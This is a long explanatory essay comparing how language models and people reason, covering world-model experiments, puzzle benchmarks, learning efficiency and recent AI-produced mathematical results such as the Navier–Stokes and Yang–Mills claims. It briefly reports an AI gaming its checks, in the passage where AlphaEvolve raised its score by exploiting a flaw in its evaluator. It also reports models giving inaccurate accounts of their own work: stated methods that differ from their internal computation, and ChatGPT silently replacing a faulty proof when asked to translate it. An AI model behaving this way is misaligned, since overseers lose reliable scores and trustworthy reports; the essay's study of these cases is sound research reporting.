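The result of the suppression experiment might reflect such a division, or complex reasoning could be more fragile than fluency, so that almost any damage would affect it first. The stroke patients rule out the second explanation in people, because they lost language and kept their reasoning. To rule it out in a model, researchers would need an intervention that destroys the model's grammar but leaves its reasoning intact.

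### Games and street maps

A model might reason in steps and still have a poor picture of what it is reasoning about. Researchers often study this in small networks, using artificial worlds whose rules they know. One such world is Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a board. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. The network learned to suggest legal moves, and in 2023 they reported that they could read the state of the board from its internal activity. When they altered this activity to represent a different board, the network suggested moves that suited the new board.

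Legal moves alone would have been weak evidence that a network keeps track of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows and seven columns. A program that picked columns at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are rarely full. They proposed a harder test, based on the fact that a network that keeps track of the board should allow the same continuations after any two openings that lead to the same board. On this test, an Othello network trained on artificially generated games did well, but one trained on championship games did badly.

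The researchers then trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each example listed a starting point, a destination and the turns in between, such as north or south-west. One network, trained on shortest routes, almost always chose a legal next turn, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible. But when the researchers replaced one turn in a hundred with a different legal turn, only about two-thirds of its routes stayed valid.

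Another network, trained on random routes, handled detours much better. But when Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct the map implied by its routes, they got streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

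For the network trained on random wandering, this conclusion now looks wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found inside it a distinct representation for nearly every intersection, along with information about which streets connect them. To test whether the network uses this map, they changed its internal position from one intersection to another one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, its next turn was the right one from the new position. When they inserted random intersections instead, this happened 8% of the time.

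The network makes wrong turns mainly because it misidentifies its current intersection, rather than because its map is inaccurate. It packs more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its internal space, so their representations overlap. When a long trip is still far from its destination, a situation that was rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for a different one can dominate. The network then makes a turn that would be legal elsewhere.

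Beckmann and colleagues checked this by strengthening the correct signal throughout each trip. The share of ordinary test routes with no illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success with detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so errors in tracking location may not be the network's only problem. In the network trained on shortest routes, they could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections, so Vafa and colleagues seem to have been right about that network.

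### Kepler or Newton

A map records what is where, but a physical theory should also apply to new questions. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be. Newton's law does this too, and it also applies to falling apples and tides.

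Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. The network predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The formula was different for each sample of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and none of the formulas resembled Newton's law of gravitation.

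Part of this test was unfair. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so a network that receives only positions has little chance of working out a force that depends on that mass. But the network also predicted forces poorly in our solar system, where it had 1% of the true values to learn from.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton*, where they argue that this result came from the way the network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, and the network started training with no information that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Their network then learned to fit an ellipse to the whole path so far and extend the path along it, much as Kepler would have done.

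To get something more like Newton, they let the network see only the most recent positions. Newton's law needs no more than this, because over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The last two positions show the planet's speed and direction, and gravity supplies the acceleration. When the network could see only those two positions, it developed internal representations of force. The restriction doesn't contain Newton's law, but the researchers chose it knowing which law they hoped to find.

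The two versions of the network solve the same problem by different procedures, and David Marr's first two levels separate the problem from the procedure in this way. Models and people also solve many of the same problems, and some of their procedures are similar. Claude gets from Dallas to Austin partly by way of Texas, uses something like a memorised table of one-digit sums, and can settle on a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it. But its way of combining an estimate with a last digit is unlike the method people learn at school, and nobody has found a close similarity between their physical machinery. The similar procedures also come from very short tasks. Each of Lindsey and colleagues' graphs covers a single token, whereas a long proof contains thousands, and researchers have yet to trace how a model finds the idea that makes such a proof work.

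## How models and people compare in learning, errors and effort

Researchers can trace a model's internal computation only for short tasks, so most comparisons with people look at behaviour. They examine how much models and people had to learn beforehand, which mistakes they make and how hard they have to work. These comparisons are easy to get wrong because a test can be harder for one side for reasons unrelated to the ability researchers want to measure.

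### What a test lets a system show

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, how well she does on a particular occasion. An exam score can misrepresent what a student knows if she panics or cheats. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should make the same distinction.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers usually suspect a model's success is a trick but take its failure as proof that it lacks the ability. A model can also fail because of how it is tested. For example, researchers can test whether a model knows that "every child have studied" is ungrammatical by asking it, or by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to "every child has studied". Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models often do better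 on the second test. Similarly, a four-year-old would do better at speaking grammatically than at answering questions about grammar.

In another study, people beat models at choosing the right verb in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people.

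Millière and Rathkopf also object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it uses a different method from ours. They think the method's generality matters more. A table of memorised sums fails on any sum it doesn't contain, but Claude's way of adding 36 and 59, by combining an estimate of the total with the last digit, works for other numbers too. Claude's method could be real competence at addition, even though it is evidence against the process claim.

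Comparisons with models can also make people seem better than they are. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, which is judging other minds against an inflated picture of our own. For example, we excuse a person's grammatical slip as a lapse of attention but treat the same slip by a model as ignorance.

Defenders of models can blame any failure on the test. The best safeguard is to remove the supposed obstacle and see whether performance improves, as Lampinen did. Even then, people can disagree about what counts as an obstacle. Models can solve letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but they do worse when researchers shuffle the alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without running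 code. But people also have to keep track of positions, so this difficulty may still be related to reasoning by analogy.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

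In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles of increasing size, with 25 attempts at each size. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to almost zero. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

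Another puzzle involved moving pairs of actors and agents across a river, where no actor may be with someone else's agent unless her own agent is there. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, also argued that the models were running out of space on the Tower of Hanoi. At about ten tokens per move, 15 discs would take more than 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models got it right, though Lawsen couldn't afford enough trials for a firm result.

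Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles in a revised version, but they rejected the argument that the models ran out of space for their answers. The models failed at eight discs, where the list of moves takes only about 2,500 tokens, and their first mistake came around move 40. They also failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the river-crossing and Tower of Hanoi tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model could get 100 pairs across the river in a boat for four, so a bigger river puzzle isn't necessarily harder. But it still had trouble with towers of about eight discs or more, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time. So Lawsen was right about the river puzzle, and Shojaee and colleagues were right that a lack of space doesn't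 fully explain the failures with the tower.

Small slips probably explain a lot of them. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, its chance of making 255 moves without a mistake is

0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.08.

So accuracy can collapse on long puzzles even if the model is as accurate on each move as before. *LEAD* (2026) likewise attributes many failures on long tasks to execution errors rather than an inability to plan. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used separate model runs for each move and chose the move by vote. It solved the tower with 20 discs, which takes over a million moves. But a constant error rate can't explain everything, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve.

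The models in this dispute are now old, but newer ones have a similar weakness. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built hidden formulas out of many small terms. They gave a model the terms found so far and 32 examples of the formula's inputs and outputs, then asked for the next term. To find it, the model has to calculate what the known terms contribute to each example and cancel that out. With 15 known terms, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 10 of 10 trials and Claude Opus 4.8 in 6 of 10. With 127 known terms, each succeeded in 3 of 100.

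When the models could write and run code, Sol solved all 50 of these longer problems and Opus solved 49. To test whether writing the code was enough by itself, Koplow and colleagues let two smaller models solve one step with code and then stopped them from running any more. The successful program was still in their context, but the models did no better than chance on the next step. They could describe the right calculation but couldn't carry it out reliably in text.

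Shojaee and colleagues refused to allow tools, and said that critics who wanted them were like a student who complains about having to do integrals by hand. Excluding tools is fair if the question is what the model's own reasoning can do. But they didn't test people on the puzzles. A person who tried to solve a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi without touching the discs or writing anything down would probably make mistakes too, and we wouldn't conclude from them that she can't reason.

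### A child's words and a model's

Critics often say that models can't be learning as people do because they need so much more data. Felin and Holweg estimate that a child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million by the age of five. They put the training text of a leading model in early 2024 at about 13 trillion tokens. The ratio is

13,000,000,000,000 ÷ 36,500,000 ≈ 356,000.

At that rate, a child would need about 1.8 million years to hear as much. A token is usually somewhat shorter than a word, so the ratio would be lower if counted in words, but still enormous.

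However, the child and the model have learned different things. A five-year-old speaks one or two languages and knows no organic chemistry, while the model has learned to write in dozens of languages and to program. But the child has learned to tie her shoes, and she has had five years of sights and sounds that the word count leaves out. To compare how efficiently they learn, we would have to choose one ability and measure how much data each needs to acquire it.

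People often reply that evolution gave the child a head start, and Felin and Holweg accept in a footnote that evolutionary history is central to how people learn. Evolution more plausibly supplied a good way of learning, such as a tendency to attend to voices and to expect the world to contain objects, than knowledge of a language. It can't have given her any English, since a baby adopted from abroad learns whatever language her new family speaks. The human genome would also fit in less than a gigabyte, far too small to hold anything like 13 trillion tokens of text. An inherited way of learning would explain why the child needs so little data, but it also implies that she and the model learn differently.

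The BabyLM Challenge is one way to test how much of a head start is needed. In this yearly contest, researchers train a language model on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a harder version (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears 10 million in about 16 months and 100 million by the age of 13. Contestants compete mostly on tests of grammar, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026). After the first round, in 2023, the organisers reported that the winning type of model had outscored models trained on trillions of words.

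So a network with no evolved knowledge of language can learn a lot of grammar from as many words as a person could hear in childhood. Most of the 13 trillion tokens must go toward other abilities, and children and models differ much less in how efficiently they learn grammar than the ratio of 356,000 implies.

The contest is still easier in some ways than learning a language as a child. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first round was the kind of language a child might meet, and some of the rest came from Wikipedia. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that a model may go through its text ten times, with no limit on computing, so a model given 100 million words can see a billion in all. Engineers also help the model learn. One winner in 2025 learned by guessing hidden words, and its designers changed the pattern of hidden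 words as training went on. A five-year-old can also do much more than the contest requires, such as follow a story or argue for what she wants.

### Predicting what people will choose

Some researchers train a model to behave like people instead of comparing a finished one with them. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues built Centaur by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 on about ten million choices people made in psychology experiments. They reported in *Nature* in July 2025 that it could predict human behaviour across 160 experiments, and they presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

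Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University doubted that Centaur understood the tasks. SciTechDaily reports that they replaced the description of a task with the instruction "Please choose option A". Anyone who understood this would choose A every time, but Centaur kept giving the answers that had been correct in the original experiment.

This is strong evidence that Centaur wasn't using the instructions the way the original participants did. It may have relied on other patterns in the data, such as a person's tendency to repeat an earlier choice. The test is fair because Centaur's makers claimed that it simulated human cognition, and people in an experiment change what they do when the instructions change. Without that claim, the test might be unfair, because the extra training rewarded Centaur for predicting participants and never for following instructions.

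Accurate predictions of people's choices are weak evidence that a model reaches those choices the way people do. Liu and Ding's result doesn't show that Centaur's predictions were wrong, and psychologists might find them useful even if the model doesn't capture how people choose.

### Whether the same problems are hard for both

If models reason as people do, we might expect the problems that take people longest to need the most work from models too. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested this with seven kinds of problem. They timed the people but counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought, because a model's running time depends on its hardware. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and a set of visual puzzles called ARC took the most.

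*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares the time people took to solve problems with the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 used. Within a kind of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, so one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Between kinds of problem, the correlation was 0.97, but that figure is based on only seven averages.

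The simplest explanation is that some problems need more steps, so anything that works in steps will take longer over them. One critic, Dujmović, gives the example of a bird and a car, which both take longer over longer journeys but don't move in the same way. De Varda and colleagues reply that they don't claim people and models use the same procedure. In Marr's terms, their result is mainly about the problem being solved.

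People take longer over sums that involve carrying when the sums are written in digits, but the difference is small and unreliable when they are written in words. Hu and Wang found the same pattern in the larger of two open models from OpenAI, which wrote significantly more tokens for sums with carrying only when they were in digits. The length of the problem alone doesn't easily explain this. But we should be careful about inferring how the model adds, since another model, Claude, can describe carrying the 1 while its internal computation does something else.

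Hu and Wang also describe an earlier experiment on where the match with people's times comes from. Researchers trained smaller models to copy the written reasoning of larger ones. The smaller models' reasoning looked similar, but their average correlation with people's times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the larger models. If the match came only from imitating text that looks thoughtful, the smaller models should have kept more of it. Much of the match seems to come from reinforcement learning.

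*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) extends the match in effort to problems that require inferring the best explanation for some facts. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match in tasks with invented words, although one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote more for the items that took people longer.

People and models also respond differently when they struggle. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that, on the same problem, models write more when they get it wrong than when they get it right, whereas people spend less time, presumably because some give up. But models sometimes seem to give up too, since Shojaee and colleagues' models wrote less as the puzzles became too hard for them.

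### Puzzles meant to defeat memory

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle and use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so memorising other puzzles shouldn't help.

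In 2020 GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles. The winner of a public contest that year solved about 20%, with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of simple operations on grids. So some of the puzzles could be solved by brute force, which isn't what Chollet wanted to measure. Progress was slow until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a puzzle.

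ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its designers left out puzzles that brute force could solve. They added more puzzles in which several rules interact or a rule depends on the context. For each puzzle, at least two people had found the solution within two attempts, while the models of the time scored below 10%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%.

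ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The best model at launch scored 0.5%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July.

On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The lower score is from a standard harness used for every company's models, and the foundation treats it as the score to use for comparisons. The higher score is from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a game.

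Whether 99.9% is a fair measure of Astra's ability depends on what those features do. If they only stop the model from losing track of earlier moves, they are like a notebook, and the lower score understates what the model can work out. If they also help decide which observations matter, they do part of the reasoning, and the higher score measures the model and the software together. Either way, the software accounts for a difference of 37 percentage points, which is a good reason not to treat one score as a measure of the model alone.

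The computer scientist Hector Zenil objects to ARC for a different reason. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he says that ARC requires a system to behave like a human, which isn't necessarily the same as being intelligent. His own test measures how well a system can compress data into a short rule and use it to predict what comes next. For example, the rule "square each whole number" compresses 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and predicts that the next number is 36. Zenil found that some newer models did worse than older ones, and he thinks developers have been optimising them for tests based on people.

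That is possible, but scores could also drop for other reasons, such as a change in how a model formats its answers. Zenil also measures models against flawless abstraction and prediction, a standard he says people don't meet either. So his test can show that models fall short of an ideal, but not whether they reason less well than people do. Zenil himself doubts that models do higher-level reasoning, though he thinks they do something more interesting than just matching patterns. He also says that the researchers who expect general intelligence to come from pattern matching and more data are more right than he first believed.

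In 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues looked more directly at how people and models reach their answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler grid puzzles built around ideas such as "inside" and "above", and asked people and models to state the rule as well as draw the answer. When the models received the grids as text, the best were about as accurate as people, but their rules more often relied on superficial features. The text represents each colour as a number, so a rule about which number is larger might fit the examples without capturing the intended idea. When the models received the grids as images, their accuracy fell sharply, but many of the rules they stated were the intended ones, which they then failed to apply. Accuracy alone would therefore have overestimated the models' grasp of the ideas with text and underestimated it with images. The stated rules are also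 imperfect evidence, because models don't always describe the method they used.

When models match people's scores on a test, this refutes the claim that models can't do the task, but it doesn't show that they do it the way people do, since two different rules can give the same answer to every puzzle in the set. Better scores can even make the procedures harder to compare, because a system that is almost always right makes few mistakes for researchers to study. Researchers would learn more about whether Astra plays the games as people do by changing a rule halfway through a game and comparing what Astra and human players try next.

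## New results produced by AI systems in mathematics and science

To test the claim that AI systems produce new results, we need problems that nobody had solved, unlike the puzzles in tests like ARC. We also need to know who chose the problem, who supplied the method, who checked the result, and whether the answer was already in the model's training data or its prompt.

### A loop that improves programs

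AlphaEvolve, a discovery system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs through variation and selection. A person writes a rough program for a task and a second program, called the evaluator, that scores any attempt. AlphaEvolve puts some of the best attempts and their scores into a prompt, and a Gemini language model suggests changes to the code. The evaluator then runs and scores the new version. A database keeps the programs that score well, along with some that score worse but work differently, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea. The process then repeats.

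AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in school needs eight multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven. It also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so you can multiply two 4 × 4 matrices by dividing each into four 2 × 2 blocks and using Strassen's method at both levels. That takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

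AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48 multiplications. Methods from around 1970 needed no more than that, but they assume that a × b equals b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. They therefore don't work when a larger matrix is divided into blocks, because each block is itself a matrix. AlphaEvolve's method does, so the saving grows with the size of the matrix. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, using it at five levels takes 48⁵, or about 255 million, multiplications, compared with about 282 million for Strassen's method.

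DeepMind's researchers chose this problem, wrote the evaluator and supplied a standard program that searches for recipes. The language model improved the search program. Anyone can check the recipe by multiplying it out, and the model can't have copied it, because nobody had published one like it. The researchers also reported that, on more than 50 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

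AlphaEvolve needs a good evaluator, though. When Terence Tao and three colleagues tried it on 67 problems later that year, it sometimes raised its score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator.

### What Lean guarantees

Lean can serve as the evaluator for proofs. Lean code states a theorem and gives a proof of it. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows from basic logical axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The check is the same whether a mathematician or a model wrote the proof.

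If the kernel works properly, an accepted proof guarantees that the statement in the code follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, runs the blog Xena. Its post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

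That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If a definition accidentally describes nothing, any claim about all objects that fit it is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

Experts can usually find such mistakes by reading the statement, but some statements are very long. Xena describes one version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions. Mathematicians trust the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, because experts have checked them. But Mathlib doesn't yet contain all the definitions needed to state the conjecture.

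Someone who receives Lean code from an AI company also has to compile it, confirm that it proves the intended statement, and check that the proof is valid. Lean has had at least one bug that put the validity of its proofs in doubt. To reduce this risk, people check the same proof with several kernels written in different programming languages, since those kernels are unlikely to share a bug.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that an accompanying argument in English is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked ChatGPT for the same argument in Lean, but it wrote a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

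### Erdős problems and the August results

Some of Erdős's problems are open mostly because few people have tried them. In October 2025, solutions credited to GPT-5 turned out to be in the existing literature, but models later began to produce new ones. In early 2026, Nautilus reports, a 23-year-old amateur named Liam Price used ChatGPT to solve the 60-year-old Erdős Problem 1196. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no number divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. Price chose the problem, the model supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians verified the solution. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture followed in May.

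At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten more results from an unreleased version of the company's Astra model. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting relied on recent ideas without proper credit. One of the two improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. Its key argument had appeared in a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, and Miller accuses OpenAI of effectively plagiarising his research.

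The other result settled whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a particular way. A group is a set of mathematical objects that combine according to certain rules. The result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called it "creative and at the same time elementary". OpenAI answered that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to its paper. It also corrected its original claim that the ten problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

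Both theorems are new, regardless of who had the ideas behind them, so they support the claim that AI systems have produced new results. The missing credit matters more for judging what the model contributed, because anyone who relied on the first announcement would have attributed Miller's argument to Astra.

A list of successes also makes it hard to tell how often a model fails. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 a problem but did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. First Proof, a test from February, avoided this because mathematicians chose its ten research problems in advance, so failures were counted along with successes. The mathematicians had already solved these problems, so a model that solved one added no new theorem.

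Scientific American describes the results as lukewarm. Daniel Litt had expected publicly available models to get two or three clearly right, and he said ten would have been very surprising. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) points out that experts had to review the proofs before anyone could be confident which were correct.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. A real fluid can't, so at that point the equations would no longer describe it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Proving any one of four statements would settle it. In statements A and B, the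 motion always stays smooth. In C and D, it can break down, and a smooth outside force may act on the fluid.

On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem. In the proof, a force sets a resting fluid in motion and creates a vortex that spirals inwards, growing thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite. That evening, Stan's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026) reported that the company had not published the proof, but OpenAI's post came with a paper and Lean code.

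According to OpenAI, the work began on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They gave the open problems to groups of agents running on a new internal model, and had some groups try to prove smoothness while others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and told them about the Euler result. They also used OpenAI's coding tool to collect useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared their role to that of a bumble bee carrying pollen.

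The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found a proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the millions of dollars.

Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already developed the general method. According to Scientific American, most experts left the outside force out of the equations because they assumed it made no difference. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa saw that a carefully chosen force might make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up this method about a year ago with the help of language models. On 15 August they used it to show that the Euler equations can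 break down under a smooth force.

Buckmaster posted the pair's result the night before OpenAI's announcement. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that their work had influenced the company's and said its model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. Howlett notes, however, that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

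The dispute also involved authorship. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster alleged that Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to obtain the result on the Euler equations with a force, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve Navier–Stokes. The company considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

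There is still some doubt about what was in the training data. The agents could also have learned the general method legitimately, since they could read a stored copy of the internet. Even a false rumour that someone has solved a problem is useful, because it suggests that the problem is worth spending millions of dollars on. But none of this amounts to a finished proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge had announced a result only for the equations without viscosity, so the agents still seem to have done a great deal of new mathematics.

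In October, Bastounis and colleagues showed that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't match its paper. One step in the paper estimates how smooth one function must be to guarantee that another has a given smoothness. The code requires five extra derivatives where the paper requires four, so the code's result is slightly weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different estimate by a different argument.

They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, who led the work, told Hindustan Times that he thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the code is enough to support the claim of a new result, but mathematicians still have to referee the paper like any other.

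Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This limit applies to a general method and doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular paper. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches in that step of the Navier–Stokes proof, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes.

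### October's manuscripts and three larger claims

In early October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Mehta gives the number as 719 in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, probably because of these retractions. The newsletter Understanding AI reports 706 "significant results", which may reflect a different way of counting.

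According to Xena, 290 theorems have Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code only proves a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem, according to the same post. In mid-November many of the other manuscripts still needed basic checks, though the post gives no reason to expect them to fail. It is too early to count all of these results as new theorems.

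In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts, including Avigad and Buzzard (2026), welcome the idea of putting all of mathematics into Lean but worry about the rush to do it. They warn that a badly done effort would probably do lasting damage.

On 26 October OpenAI claimed three larger results. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment in every direction. Such a set can have zero area, but under the conjecture it must still have the same dimension as the space around it. Mathematicians had proved this in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI says that its proof works in any number of dimensions.

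Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which roughly says that the time needed to solve the kind of problem SAT solvers work on grows exponentially, in the worst case, with the number of true-or-false choices. Many results about what computers can't do quickly depend on it. OpenAI released the model's output for both, and in early November Hindustan Times reported that experts could begin working out what the results meant.

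The remaining claim was that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. A full solution to this Millennium problem would also have to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI kept its 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it. In November the committee released the Lean code and an assessment, but not the long document.

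Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a critic of hype in physics, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code doesn't prove what OpenAI announced and establishes only "weak existence". Physicists can approach the theory through a series of approximations, and a weak existence proof shows that these have some kind of limit without showing much about it. Similarly, you can know that an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 must bunch up somewhere without knowing where.

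The official description of the problem excludes weak existence unless the proof also establishes properties such as the mass gap. If Woit is right about what the code proves, the code may be a correct proof of a new theorem, but it wouldn't solve the existence part of the Millennium problem.

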